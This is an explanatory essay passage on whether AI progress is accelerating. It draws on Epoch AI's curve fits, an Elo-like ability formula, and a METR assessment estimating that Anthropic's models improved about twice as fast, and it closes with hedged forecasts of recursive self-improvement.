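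Mathematics and software resemble games more than most work does, because a computer can check many proofs and run tests on code. Models have already passed experts on some of these tasks. The examples in *From AGI to ASI* include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. If progress slowed sharply once models had no better human examples to learn from, the slowdown should be visible in these fields.

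*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and checked how well each predicted later ones. Two separate straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

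Epoch AI built one measure from several mathematics tests, using a formula much like Elo's. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The question takes the place of the opponent, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. As with Elo ratings, equal gains on this scale may not take equal effort.

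The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for these tasks and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The early data for this measure is also limited. The pattern resembles Go, where progress sped up when developers introduced a new method. Companies began training models heavily on problems with checkable answers at about the time reasoning models appeared.

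Later evidence comes from the evaluation group METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

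On the main index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other companies' models. METR suggests that tests may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. Lorica also cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

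METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, a kind of feedback that chess and Go engines never had. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) finds that if each speed-up led to another, a simple extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no clear bottleneck in the way. One year of faster progress is too little evidence to tell whether the acceleration will continue. In Go, the rapid gains of AlphaGo's two years didn't last once DeepMind stopped spending on the game.
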